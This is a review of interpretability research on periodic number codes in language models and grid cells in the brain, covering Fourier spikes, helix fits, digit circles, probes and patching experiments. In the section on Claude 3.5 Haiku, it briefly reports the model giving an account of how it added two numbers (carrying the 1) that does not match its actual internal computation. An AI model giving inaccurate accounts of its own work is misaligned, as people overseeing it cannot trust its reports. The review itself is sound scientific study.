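# Periodic codes for number and space in neural networks and brains

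## What periodic codes are and what it means for two systems to converge

A periodic code represents a quantity by activity that repeats at regular intervals of that quantity. The hour hand of a clock, for example, shows the time within a twelve-hour cycle but not the day. Two very different kinds of network have periodic codes that no engineer designed. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from text to predict what comes next, and they represent whole numbers partly by position within cycles of 2, 5 and 10. In the brains of rats and other mammals, nerve cells called grid cells fire at regularly spaced locations as the animal moves across the floor.

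The resemblance bears on the universality hypothesis, the claim that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. If the claim holds, findings from one network could apply to another that nobody has examined. How much would apply depends on what the two networks share, and "the same code" can mean at least four things.

### Three ways to represent a quantity

Suppose a network has to represent a whole number between 0 and 59. It could use a firing rate that rises with the number. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) found a population of neurons in monkeys with activity graded by the number of items in view, from 2 to 32. A single neuron could in principle represent all sixty numbers, but it would need sixty distinguishable firing rates, and noise makes similar rates hard to tell apart.

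Another option is to give each cell a preferred value. *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* starts from recordings in neurosurgical patients, in which some cells responded most strongly to one number between one and five, and more weakly the further the number of dots was from it. Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, call the rising or falling rate "summation coding" and the preferred values "numerosity-selective coding". Both are magnitude codes, meaning that nearby quantities produce similar activity, distant ones produce different activity, and the pattern never repeats. With one cell per value, representing 0 to 59 takes 60 cells.

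A periodic code can cover the same range with 12 units, arranged in three cycles of 3, 4 and 5 positions with one unit for each position. A number is divided by 3, by 4 and by 5, and in each cycle the unit that stands for the remainder is switched on. The number 37 leaves remainders of 1, 1 and 2, so its code is (1, 1, 2). The length of a cycle is called its period, the position within it is the phase, and the remainder is the residue, as in 37 mod 5 = 2. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) uses cycles of these lengths in some of its tests of an artificial memory.

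No single cycle identifies the number. A residue of 2 in the cycle of 5 fits 2, 7, 12 and nine more numbers up to 57. Of these, only 17, 37 and 57 also have a residue of 1 in the cycle of 4, and only 37 also has a residue of 1 in the cycle of 3.

| Number | mod 3 | mod 4 | mod 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 38 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 57 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 97 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

By the Chinese remainder theorem, if no two cycle lengths share a factor larger than 1, the residues together identify exactly one number between 0 and the product of the lengths minus one. Here, 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 units can distinguish 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 numbers. The pattern repeats after 60 numbers, so 97 has the same residues as 37.

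The product of the periods grows much faster than their sum. He and Wu give the example of periods 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, where 28 units distinguish 2,310 values. In *Triangular lattice neurons may implement an advanced numeral system*, Burak, Brookings and Fiete use periods 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19, which represent one million by its remainders, (1, 10, 0, 9, 11). With these periods, 80 units cover every number below 1,007,760.

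The saving depends on the choice of periods. When cycle lengths share factors, the number of distinct states falls from their product to their least common multiple, so cycles of 4 and 6 distinguish 12 values, not 24. Yim, Sadun and colleagues (2021) set this out for an idealised grid code in *Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs*. By this standard, the periods of 2, 5 and 10 in language models are a poor choice. Their least common multiple is 10, so together they give only the last digit of a number, and 37, 47 and 97 look identical. A model that handles larger numbers also needs a longer period or some kind of magnitude code. The periods of grid cells are lengths in centimetres, not whole numbers, so this rule does not strictly apply to them. Burak and colleagues found by numerical calculation that the range still grows exponentially with the number of periods.

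Addition is easy in a residue code because each cycle can be added separately, wrapping round where necessary. For example, 15 is (0, 3, 0) and 37 is (1, 1, 2), so their sum is (1, 0, 2), the code for 52. No cycle carries into another, so all of them can work at once. Burak and colleagues point out that computer engineers use residue number systems for this reason.

With a periodic code, numbers that are close together no longer have similar codes. 37 and 38 differ in all three cycles, while 37 and 57 differ in only one. A slip of one position in the cycle of 3 therefore turns 37 into 57, an error of 20, whereas a slightly misjudged firing rate would have given 36 or 39. He and Wu distinguish estimating from counting in the same way. Estimates rely on a graded magnitude, so their errors grow in proportion to the number, while a count kept on cycles is exact unless one of the cycles slips.

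### Place cells, grid cells and path integration

The same options exist for location. Place cells, in a brain region called the hippocampus, have preferred values, so each fires in one or a few places. A grid cell, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fires at many places that form a repeating triangular lattice. A grid module is a group of grid cells whose lattices share the same spacing and orientation and differ only in phase. A rodent has only a handful of modules, according to Dorrell and Whittington's review *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (2026). The active cells in one module give the animal's position within a cycle, in two directions at once. Modules with different spacings play the same role as the cycles of 3, 4 and 5.

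Researchers link grid cells mainly to path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* notes that animals depend on it when landmarks are absent, and that its errors accumulate over time. Dorrell and Whittington explain why a lattice suits the task. With place cells, updating is simple because the active cell and the direction of the step determine which cell comes next, but every position needs its own cell. Cells with several irregularly scattered firing places could cover more ground, but the brain would have to learn a separate rule for every combination of active cells. Within a grid module, all the lattices are shifted copies of one another, so a step north from any of a cell's firing places always leads to the same next cell.

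### Finding a period in a set of embeddings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or other short pieces of text, and replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that it learned in training. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models gives each whole number from 0 to 999 its own token. Each of these numbers n therefore has one embedding, e(n), and researchers can put the embeddings in numerical order and look for repeating patterns.

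The tool for this is the discrete Fourier transform. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, write it as

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), summed over n = 0, 1, …, N − 1,

where N is the count of numbers (here 1,000) and ν is a frequency, one of the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on. A frequency of ν corresponds to a period of T = 1/ν. The exponential term is a pointer that turns at a steady speed as n goes up and completes one turn every T numbers. The transform multiplies each embedding by the pointer's position and adds up the results. Where the embeddings vary in step with the pointer, the products reinforce one another. Otherwise they largely cancel.

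For example, a single coordinate of the embedding might equal +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. At a period of 2, the pointer also alternates between +1 and −1, so every product is +1, the sum is 1,000/√1,000, and its square, the power, is 1,000. At every other frequency in the list, the sum is exactly zero. For real embeddings, researchers add up the power over all coordinates. A Fourier spike at period T means that this total is visibly higher there than at neighbouring frequencies.

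A spike shows that the embeddings as a set vary strongly at that period, but not that the model has a separate cycle of that length. Any pattern that depends only on the last digit can have power only at multiples of 1/10, which include the frequencies for periods 10, 5 and 2. A single feature that marks numbers ending in 7 would produce all three spikes.

### The helix

The Fourier transform picks out repetition, but numbers also have a size. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula with room for both. They model a network's internal activity for a number a as

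helix(a) = C · B(a)ᵀ, with B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)].

The first entry of B(a) is the number itself, which moves the point steadily along a straight line. Each cosine and sine pair moves the point around a circle once every T numbers. With one circle, the point traces a helix, like the thread of a screw. When there are several circles, they all share the same straight direction. The matrix C, which Kantamneni and Tegmark fit by linear regression, maps B(a) into the much larger space of the model's activity.

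Kantamneni and Tegmark represent each number with nine entries, a linear term plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 37 and 47 have the same phase in the cycles of 2, 5 and 10, so six of their nine entries are identical. Only the linear term and the period-100 pair distinguish them. Period 2 does not trace a circle, because its sine is zero at every whole number and its cosine alternates between +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. The choice of 100 was partly a judgement. Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of slow cycles in the spectrum, but they included this one because its peak was large and because people write numbers in base ten.

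### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. It computes a weighted sum of the activity for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. To test for residues, Fu and colleagues train a probe with T possible answers to predict n mod T from the embedding e(n). They score it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect classification. Plain accuracy would be misleading because guessing is right half the time for a period of 2 but only a tenth of the time for a period of 10. If the embeddings place the ten possible last digits at separate points around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a linear probe can classify them easily.

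A probe can also fit its training labels when the embeddings don't represent the property being tested. Yim and colleagues recall a classical theorem that a linear classifier with at least as many inputs as examples can reproduce any labels, provided the examples are not specially aligned. There are only 1,000 single-token numbers, and embeddings often have at least that many coordinates. Researchers therefore have to test the probe on numbers left out of its training, and Fu and colleagues do hold some out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, recommend also training the same kind of probe on random labels and counting only how much better it does on the real property.

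Even a valid probe shows only that the information is present, and later stages of the network may not use it. To test whether they do, researchers use a causal intervention: they change the internal activity on purpose and check whether the output changes as predicted.

The most common form is activation patching. Researchers run the model on "37 + 5" and save its activity at the token for 37, at some layer. They then run it on "12 + 5", replace the activity at the token for 12 with the saved values, and let the model finish. If the answer moves from 17 towards 42, the saved activity carried the number in a form that the rest of the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark test the helix by inserting the point that the formula predicts for 37 instead of the saved activity. If the answer moves about as far as before, the formula captures what the model needs for addition.

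A researcher can also erase information from a model's activity by removing the direction along which a probe reads it, then check whether the model gets worse at its task. If performance doesn't drop, the result is hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues caution, the model may hold the same information in two places and use the remaining copy.

Probes and interventions can give very different results. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid and applied both methods at every layer. In the last layers, a probe on the image patches that contained shapes could predict the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet overwriting those patches had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but overwriting them changed the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2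 to 1. This is one small model and an artificial task, but it is enough to show that neither method can substitute for the other.

### Four degrees of convergence

Two systems may show the same periods, hold the same readable residues, perform the same computation, or have codes that arose from the same cause. Each is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

Two systems can converge in the sense that the same periods are visible in both, which Fu and colleagues call spectral convergence. Showing this takes only a Fourier spectrum of each system. It is a weak finding, because Fu and colleagues also found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in a simple count of how often each number occurs in a body of text, with no model involved. Comparing a language model with a brain also requires restating the claim, because the period of a number code is a count and the period of a grid cell is a distance,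 so the two can never be equal. One can instead compare whether both codes have a few discrete periods and how the periods within each system relate to one another.

*The same residues are readable.* This is geometric convergence, and the evidence for it is a linear probe that can read the residues of numbers it wasn't trained on. Fu and colleagues prove that a Fourier spike is necessary for this kind of convergence but not sufficient. The equivalent test for grid cells is to decode the animal's position within the cycle from the activity of one module.

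In one sense of convergence, two systems perform the same computation. Spectra and probes cannot settle whether they do, because different procedures can use the same code. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two such procedures in small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Both start by placing the two numbers on a circle. The Clock algorithm then adds their angles, which requires multiplying the inputs together. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. On a twelve-hour dial, the pairs 1 and 5, and 2 and 4, both add up to 6, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 3. The hours 8 and 10 also give 6, once past twelve, but their midpoint lies towards 9. All three midpoints are on one line through the centre, so the line gives the sum. Identifying the line requires only an absolute value,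 which a network's standard components compute easily.

Whether the two count as different depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined networks of both types and described them as versions of a single procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In one Pizza network that added modulo 59, for example, a neuron that responded strongly to some number also responded strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, and groups of such neurons with different spacings together identified the answer. Networks can share a procedure and still differ in how they carry it out, so a claim that two networks compute in the same way has to specify the level of detail. The finer level is the relevant one for predicting what happens when a particular component fails.

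Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Their interventions indicate that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same cycles of 2, 5 and 10 that it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. The model's activity for the months does form a circle, but the model does not do the addition by moving six places around it.

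*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such gaps. It proves that simple two-layer networks can have similar representations but different functions, or the same function but different representations. For example, if the hidden layer is scrambled in any reversible way and the output layer undoes the scrambling, the network behaves exactly as before. The paper also finds that networks can use far fewer representations if they must withstand random disturbance of their connections. A shared code may therefore be a sign of shared pressures even where it does not reveal a shared function.

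*The code has the same cause.* Fu and colleagues borrow the biological term "convergent evolution" for systems that separately develop similar representations because they face the same constraints, as vertebrates and cephalopods separately evolved eyes. Researchers can test a suspected cause in a language model by retraining the model with only that factor changed and checking whether the code still appears. A shared cause does not guarantee the other kinds of agreement. When Fu and colleagues trained networks of different designs on identical text, all of them developed the spikes, but only some had readable residues.

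Nobody can rerun the rat's evolution, so the evidence on what caused the brain's code has to come from theory and from artificial networks built as models of the brain. Numbers in text are written in decimal notation, where the last digit repeats every ten, so a period of 10 is in the data before any learning begins. An open floor has no such cycle, and the spacings of 30 to 70 centimetres that Burak and colleagues cite for grid cells come from the animal's brain. If the two codes do have a common cause, it is probably something like the advantage of using few units or of making addition easy.

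## Periodic number codes found in trained language models

Most research on periodic codes in full-sized language models builds on *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* by Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024). They took the Fourier transform of the number embeddings in GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and found tall spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The corresponding frequencies are all multiples of 1/10 (5/10, 4/10, 2/10 and 1/10). Other pretrained models had similar spectra.

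Zhou and colleagues also examined how GPT-2-XL adds, and several groups have since intervened on the number codes of larger models.

### Rough size and exact digits

GPT-2-XL is a transformer, the most common design for language models. Each of its 48 layers has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that processes the activity at each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns this total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

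Zhou and colleagues trained the model further on sums of numbers up to 260, with wordings such as "Put together 15 and 93", until it got 99.7% of unseen problems right. They then converted each module's output into logits to see which answers it favoured. For 15 + 93, some modules favoured all the numbers close to the correct answer, 108, while others favoured numbers of any size that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. The MLP in layer 33, for example, raised the logits of even numbers.

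To test whether the model needs both kinds of output, they removed the high and low frequencies separately. The boundary was a period just above 10, so the high frequencies included the cycles of 2, 5 and 10. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Modules filtered | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
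| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 but still get the last digit right. Without high frequencies in the attention modules, it missed by less than 6. The MLPs therefore seem to supply most of the information about size, and the attention modules most of the information about the last digit. The MLPs probably also hold a partial copy of the last-digit information, because removing their high frequencies barely lowers accuracy when the attention modules still have theirs, but lowers it by a further 51 points when they don't.

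This experiment removed a whole band at once, so it cannot show which of the short cycles matters. It also used a model with extra training on addition. Zhou and colleagues found similar spikes in the module outputs of two models without that training, GPT-J and Phi-2, after showing them four worked examples. GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases, and Phi-2's in 73%. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the figure was 100%, but outsiders cannot inspect those models, and the errors alone are weak evidence because a person who forgets to carry also misses by 10.

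A GPT-2-XL trained on addition from random weights, without pretraining on text, had no spikes. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it pretrained number embeddings and kept them fixed.

### Writing a number into a model with the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark set a harder test: they wrote numbers into models from their helix formula alone.

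The experiments used GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without further training. The models solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of the 10,000 possible sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Limiting the inputs to 99 kept every answer to a single token. It also avoided a break in how GPT-J represents numbers. Values along the main direction of variation rise steadily up to 99 and then jump, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

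The spectrum of GPT-J's activity after its first layer had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The peak at 2 disappeared when Kantamneni and Tegmark analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, because the spectrum of an odd count of numbers has no frequency with a period of exactly 2. They treat the spectrum as preliminary and base their conclusions on the interventions.

To fit the helix, they recorded the activity at the token for the first number in each sum, one layer at a time. They used principal component analysis to reduce this activity to the 100 dimensions along which it varied most. They then fitted the formula's nine entries to those 100 values and mapped the result back to the activity's original dimensions.

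For the test itself, they patched the fitted point for the right first number into a sum with the wrong one and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose, averaged over 100 pairs of sums. They compared the helix with the real saved activity, with the same circles minus the straight direction, with the top nine principal components, and with a ninth-degree polynomial. The largest rises at any layer of GPT-J were:

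| What they inserted | Rise in the logit of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Real saved activity | 8.34 |
| Helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 7.21 |
| Circles only | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the real activity. The most impressive comparison is with the principal components, the nine directions that capture the most variation in the activity. The helix outperformed them with the same number of dimensions.

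Leaving out the straight direction made little difference, but the model may still need a number's size. The period-100 circle goes round only once between 0 and 99, so it also puts these numbers in order, except that 99 ends up next to 0.

Several checks make overfitting unlikely. The helix still outperformed the principal components when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. When they erased the helix's dimensions from GPT-J's activity, performance fell about as much as when they erased the whole layer's activity at that token.

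Results on other tasks were mixed. The helix did better than the principal components when GPT-J subtracted 23 or told odd from even. It did worse when the model divided by 5 and dropped the remainder, multiplied by 1.5, or solved x − a = 0. The gap was large for multiplication, at 5.16 against 6.65. GPT-J's code for numbers evidently contains something the helix formula leaves out.

### Addition as rotation

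Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models use the Clock algorithm and add the two numbers' angles on each circle of the helix.

Adding angles on the period-10 circle gives the last digit of 7 + 5. Each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of 2. On the period-100 circle, each step is 3.6 degrees, so the same sum is 25.2 + 18 = 43.2 degrees, the position of 12.

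The fast circle is still useful because neighbouring numbers on the slow circle are so close together that a little noise would turn 12 into 11 or 13. If the slow circle only narrows the answer to somewhere between 8 and 16, the last digit, 2, from the fast circle picks out 12.

A network does not store angles as such. It has the cosine and sine of each angle, and adding angles then means multiplying:

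cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

The cosine and sine are −0.309 and −0.951 for 7, and −1 and 0 for 5. The formulas give 0.309 and 0.951, the cosine and sine of 72 degrees.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J adds two numbers, layer by layer. A few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention module), mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last token of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum at that token, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. At some layers, a nine-entry helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the last token's activity better than 27 principal components did.

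About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough for it to solve 80% of the addition problems. The input to these neurons rose and fell with the two numbers and their sum, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 or 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real inputs with fitted waves of those periods, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones.

Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the helices of the two numbers go into layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J and that the helix of the sum comes out, but they could not find the multiplication in between. The Pizza algorithm also starts from circles and arrives at the right sum, so the inputs and outputs alone do not prove that GPT-J uses the Clock. The evidence is even weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the three models at addition, because the helix of the sum accounted for less of the activity at the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark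 suspect that Llama's MLPs, which have a different design, allow for other methods.

A straight line fits GPT-J's codes for 0 to 99 very well (R² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect), but adding positions on that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Circles make neighbouring numbers easier to tell apart, since 57 and 58 are 36 degrees apart on the period-10 circle, whereas a line has to be extremely precise to separate them.

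When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the final layers. The logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. The answers that were 10 too low do not appear to come from missed carries, since they were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more.

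### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers at a time and found that most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 (833), for example, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. The pattern held when the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when they differed in the units, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. If the model compared sizes directly, numbers that differ by hundreds should be much easier to tell apart than those that differ by a few units.

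Levy and Geva concluded that models represent each decimal digit on its own circle. They trained probes to map a model's activity for a number to a point on a circle for each digit, and tested them on 200 held-out numbers. The probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In other bases, accuracy was usually below 20%, although it was higher in base 5. Probes that used a single circle for the whole value, up to 2,000, were right less than 1% of the time.

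The circle for the units digit is the same as the period-10 circle of the helix. The tens circle is close to the period-100 circle, but a number's position on it changes only when the tens digit changes. It puts 30 and 39 at the same point, while the period-100 circle puts them 32 degrees apart. A probe could probably read most tens digits from a smooth circle too, so the probe results do not show which description is better.

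Levy and Geva reversed a model's activity along the two directions that a probe uses to read one digit, in an early layer, while the model worked out "375 + 0" and similar sums. This moves the digit halfway round its circle, which shifts it by 5, so flipping the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the exact target in only 10 to 15% of cases and an answer close to it in about half. A comparable intervention based on a straight line produced the target less than 1% of the time.

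The digit circles clearly affect the answer, but something else in the activity counteracts the change. One candidate is the period-2 feature, because adding 5 to the last digit switches a number between odd and even, and an intervention on the period-10 circle alone may leave the old parity in place. Levy and Geva mention that the model may hold several copies of the number, or may have passed some of the information on before the layer they changed.

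### Weekdays and months

Circles also appear for concepts that are themselves cyclic. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for them with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They grouped similar components and looked at the shape each group traced. The days of the week and the months lay in order around circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

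They then gave the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the same circles but solved only 8 and 10, so having a periodic code does not mean that a model can calculate with it.

In Llama and Mistral, Engels and colleagues moved the representation of the prompt's weekday to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activity at that token to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing all of the layer's activity at that token. They concluded that the models use the circles to do the calculation.

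Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B turns such questions into ordinary sums. Both findings can hold because the two experiments concern different points in the process. Engels and colleagues changed the input day or month and showed that the model reads it from a circle. Feucht and colleagues looked at the last token, where the model combines the month with the number of months to add. This happens in layer 18, but they found no circle for the resulting month until layers 22 to 25.

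They also moved the activity for "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt. The model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. When they did the same with questions the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it output the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. On those questions, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

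Researchers also dispute whether the circle represents times between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies a little towards Tuesday on Mistral's circle, and "very early on Monday" a little towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B with exact clock times. The time of day moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much.

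When Gupta and colleagues pushed the model's activity along the circle towards the next day, the hour the model predicted for a train hardly changed. A push of the same size out of the plane of the circle changed it by one or two hours. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web text, the weekdays formed seven clusters with nothing between them. The researchers conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

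Their result is also a reason for caution about the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a period-100 circle without the numbers that end in 3, and found that 3, 13, 23 and so on fell into the right gaps. But these are still whole numbers that appear in the model's training text, so a smooth curve through them is not evidence that the point halfway between 36 and 37 represents 36.5 in the model.

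### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue instead that models have no general method for arithmetic and rely on a large collection of simple rules. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

The researchers used activation patching to find the neurons that matter most for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly. They plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem. One neuron responded to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of those answers. Others responded to simpler patterns, such as the first number being even. None of these rules gives the answer to 226 − 68 by itself. But if one neuron raises the logits of 150 to 180 and another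 raises those of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both, and a few more rules can single out 158.

An automatic test matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off the neurons for all the rules that apply to a given problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons at random. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but their combined effect in favor of the correct answer was weaker.

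Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic features as one part of this larger collection of rules. The two accounts overlap considerably, because many of the rules are periodic. A neuron that responds to even numbers has a period of 2, and one that favours answers ending in 8 has a period of 10.

Feucht and colleagues show how a set of rules can also be a clock. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Accuracy fell from 95% to 24% without them, and was still 86% when they were the only neurons left in that layer's MLP. The neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the model works with hours, one neuron in the period-5 group multiplies a signal that the starting hour is a multiple of 5 by a signal that the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. On its own,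 this neuron looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules. But each neuron in the group also pushes the activity in its own direction on the period-5 circle, and the combined push points to the remainder of the sum when divided by 5.

The multiplication here is built into Llama's MLPs, which multiply two signals in every neuron. GPT-J's MLPs do not, which supports Kantamneni and Tegmark's suspicion that the two models compute the sum in different ways, even though both start from similar circles.

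Each account covers something that the other does not. The helix explains why a formula fitted to some numbers works for others, and why the model uses the same neurons for months, hours and plain sums. The rules are a better guide to operations other than addition, since about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it and the helix fits poorly for multiplication. The rules also cover the later layers, where the model turns a sum into one particular token and where Feucht and colleagues did not trace the steps. It is still disputed whether the neurons with no obvious period, such as the one for 150 to 180, read the size of the number from the helix or from some other code.

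Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mixture. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and, in parallel, another to work out its last digit. The second path includes a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that indicates an answer ending in 5. This feature is periodic in both numbers, but it works like an entry in an addition table and involves no visible rotation. The two paths together give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the 1, as taught at school.

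### Newer models and longer numbers

All the interventions above used models released in 2024 or earlier, but Fu and colleagues examined the spectra of some newer ones. They found the spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama 4 and Kimi-Linear, which isn't a standard transformer. They also trained linear probes on the embeddings of eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The table shows the scores for five of them, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

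| Model | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 5 | mod 7 | mod 9 | mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

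All the models represent residues modulo 2, 5 and 10, which follow from a number's last digit, but they differ widely on other residues. DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest, has readable residues even modulo 7, which no simple rule about digits would give. The residues that the models share therefore don't indicate which others a model represents.

Most of this research concerns numbers that fit in one token. Fu and colleagues also probed numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens, by reading the activity at the last token in a middle layer. For Llama-3-8B, the probes scored 99.1 for residues modulo 10, 98.5 for modulo 100, 92.1 for modulo 1,000 and −0.5 for modulo 7.

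Llama's tokenizer makes the high scores less surprising. It splits a six-digit number into two groups of three digits, so the last token alone determines the residue modulo 10, 100 or 1,000. Residues modulo 7 depend on both tokens, and the probe failed on them. Fu and colleagues could also read residues modulo 10,000, which require a digit from the first group, and this is better evidence that the model combines its tokens.

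Levy and Geva's result for Mistral 7B is stronger evidence. That model gives every digit its own token, yet the probes recovered all the digits of a number from the activity at its last digit. The model needs a few layers to combine the digits, so Levy and Geva left the earliest layers out of their average. It is less clear how such a model then adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model with single-digit tokens needs some further procedure to collect the digits, and they tested the Clock only on numbers that are single tokens.

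## Magnitude codes and counting in language models

The helix represents a number's size along a straight direction, but Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it only to numbers below 100. Over a wider range, a model could space numbers on a linear scale, where the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 990 to 1,000. It could also use a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal distances, so 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. Both are magnitude codes because neither repeats. Language models also have magnitude codes for quantities that aren't written in the text, such as the number of characters so far on a line.

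### Logarithmic number lines

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, tested six models of up to 8 billion parameters on numbers from 1 to 20 and on groups of numbers around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. Each prompt contained three examples, such as "52=52", followed by a number for the model to copy. They recorded the activity at the last equals sign and used principal component analysis (PCA) to project it onto the direction along which it varied most.

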